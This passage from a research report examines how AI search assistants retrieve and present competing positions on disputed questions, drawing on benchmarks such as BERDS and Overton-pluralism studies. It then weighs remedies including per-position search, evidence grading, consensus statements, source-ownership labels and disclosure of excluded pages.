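Maximal marginal relevance removed about half of the lean, even though it ignores positions. The fixed quota did clearly better in the "against" collection, but in the "for" collection the difference could be due to chance. The quota had an advantage because it could search the top 50 documents when one side was short, while the other methods had only the top 20.

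In the "against" collection, maximal marginal relevance let in slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did (0.90 per question versus 0.99), yet it left a larger lean. Keeping out suspect documents therefore mattered less than including some from the other side.

### Do searches find every position?

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark for measuring how often a search finds every position on a question. Its 3,208 questions, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", come from opinion surveys and debate collections and have an average of 2.3 positions each. A search succeeds only if its first five passages, of about 100 words each, together include all the positions.

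| Collection searched | Every position in the top five (best retriever) | Every position in the pooled top 100s of the other retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Google results | 35.4% | 81.0% |
| A large copy of the web | 39.5% | 89.2% |

The missing positions were usually on the web, but they ranked too low. In the best combination, about two-thirds of the top five passages supported some position. If each of those passages were equally likely to support either of two sides, the top five would include both sides about 75% of the time. The actual figure was 39.5%. Some of the shortfall comes from questions with more than two positions or few relevant passages, but some probably comes from passages on the same side ranking together.

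When the retrievers failed to find both sides, they more often found the side that supported the proposition in the question. Using one side's claim as the query also retrieved more passages for that side. Maximal marginal relevance improved coverage in only four of eight combinations of retriever and collection, and in all eight it retrieved more passages that supported no position.

The benchmark's automatic judge is not very accurate. It matched human labels 87.6% of the time when deciding whether a passage contained a position, but a judge that always answered "no" would have matched about 83%. The retrievers also date from 2024 or earlier. But there are few alternatives. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation and found one that tests how well a system combines different opinions and two, including BERDS, that test whether it finds them.

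### Do answers cover every view?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, evaluated the answers instead of the search results. They asked 1,208 Americans for their views on some of 60 questions, then had them rate how well eight models' answers represented those views. The researchers grouped participants by which statements they agreed with, and counted a group's view as covered if the group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

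A question about gun control produced six groups. An answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity, so the same answer would score about 0.66 if those two groups held about two-thirds of the participants.

The models' average scores for covering the different views on a question ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. Covering one view per question would have scored 0.169, so there were typically about six views and the models covered two or three. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.687. On the weighted version, all but one model scored lower than they would have by covering only the most popular view each time.

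Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models that covered more views tended to be the ones people in another study had judged more politically slanted. The comparison includes only seven models, and the correlation of −0.41 could easily be chance. It is still plausible that a bland answer seems neutral because it leaves views out.

The questions were mostly about values, such as whether the government should restrict guns, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence about how search-grounded assistants handle disputed facts. A high score also wouldn't prove that a factual answer is good, since a group can feel well represented by an answer that repeats its mistake.

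Newer benchmarks find other weaknesses in how models write about positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits real people's comments into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs, which is a reason not to use saved memories when answering disputed questions. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) asked models to answer from one specified perspective. The models included most of the right content but added a lot from outside that perspective, even when the researchers gave them exactly the right documents. An assistant that presents each side in turn could therefore mix the two sides' arguments.

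### Remedies at each stage

A developer can act at several points between the question and the published answer, and each remedy leaves a different problem unsolved.

| Stage | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Search for each position separately | It finds pages for baseless positions too |
| Selection | Grade the evidence for each claim | Early evidence for a true claim may be weak |
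| Writing | State how far experts agree | Few questions have a survey of experts |
| Citation | Label who owns or funds a source | Readers may ignore the label |
| Disclosure | List what a filter removed | Nobody knows whether readers would use it |

An assistant can search separately for each position on a disputed question. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list the possible positions, ran a search for each and took the top results from each list in turn. Coverage improved in six of the eight combinations tested, though the gains were small. With keyword search over Google results, it rose from 21.6% to 25.0% of questions. Taking pages in turn also avoids reciprocal rank fusion's bias towards general pages over specialised ones.

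This method can't find a position that the model doesn't generate. It also needs a later quality check, because a search for evidence that the earth is flat will return pages arguing that it is. A fixed quota has the same problem, because two pages for and two against suit a question on which experts are split but create false balance on a settled one. Yang and colleagues chose topics with no widely accepted answer, so their results don't show what a quota does on settled questions. Their program for labelling documents also made mistakes, usually by confusing "for" with "against", and mislabelled at least one of the five documents for 23% to 31% of questions.

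An assistant can instead aim to match the spread of opinion in a collection, which suits a question about what guests thought of a hotel but not a factual dispute. Agrawal and colleagues labelled the opinions in seller forums and hotel reviews before indexing them, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 79.2% of the time in a test on the forums.

An assistant could grade evidence by claim, as medical guideline panels already do. WHO rated the evidence on whether ivermectin reduces COVID-19 deaths, and its rating applied to that claim wherever it appeared. A credibility rating for the journal that published the claim would not have covered the claim elsewhere. An assistant could quote such a grade where one exists and describe the type of evidence where none does. In April 2020, it could have told readers that the evidence for airborne spread of the coronavirus came from laboratory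 tests and air samples, and that nobody had yet shown how often people caught the virus that way.

It is less clear whether models can grade evidence themselves. In the tests on fictional cases described earlier, some models identified the more reliable source but didn't follow it. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second model check each cited page against explicit criteria before the reader sees the answer. They haven't tested this, and it would add a step to answering every question.

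Early in a dispute, an evidence grade also can't show whether a claim is true. The evidence for airborne spread of Covid in April 2020 and the evidence for ivermectin as a treatment in March 2021 would both have received low grades, but only the claim about airborne spread was true.

**Stating the strength of consensus.** In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected their estimates of the consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change, but did not increase their support for public action.

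An assistant can use the same approach to report a lack of consensus. In 2013, a panel of prominent American economists split almost evenly on whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. One sentence with that result and its date would inform readers better than five links. Most disputes have no such survey, and a model that estimates consensus from a few pages would repeat any skew in them.

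Labels that identify a site's owner help most with the lookalike local news sites described earlier, where readers are mainly mistaken about who is paying. But their effect may be small. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett and colleagues (2022) encouraged some participants in a large American sample to install NewsGuard's browser extension. On average, the labels didn't measurably change which news people read or correct their false beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable sites may have switched to better ones. Those labels rated reliability, but a plain statement that a candidate's supporters run a site might work better.

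The information for such labels is becoming easier to get in Europe. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required news outlets to publish who owns them, but the Act doesn't require an assistant to pass that information on.

An assistant could disclose what it excluded, for example by stating that it searched only health authorities or that it dropped six of 20 pages because of their credibility ratings. Google has long shown a similar notice on its results pages when it removes a link after a copyright complaint. In April 2020, a reader who learned that an answer came only from health authorities would have had a reason to look elsewhere. A full list might draw readers to the sites the filter was meant to keep out, so it may be enough to tell most readers the rule and the number of pages removed, and give researchers access to the list.

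UK and EU law doesn't yet require companies to disclose the sources that their assistants excluded. In the UK, the CMA's order requires Google to attribute publishers' content clearly. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

A published rule may also differ from what the assistant does. The Icelandic system's instructions included a list of trusted websites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without that list, and it raised the share of citations to the listed sites only from 12% to 21%. In the reviewed answers, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the separate runs that tested the list, which used the same model and nearly the same instructions, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The researchers collected the two sets of answers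 a few days apart, with citations in different formats, and could not tell which difference mattered. Disclosing only the instructions would have given readers a poor idea of which sources they were getting, so a useful disclosure would have to include a record of the pages retrieved, removed and cited.
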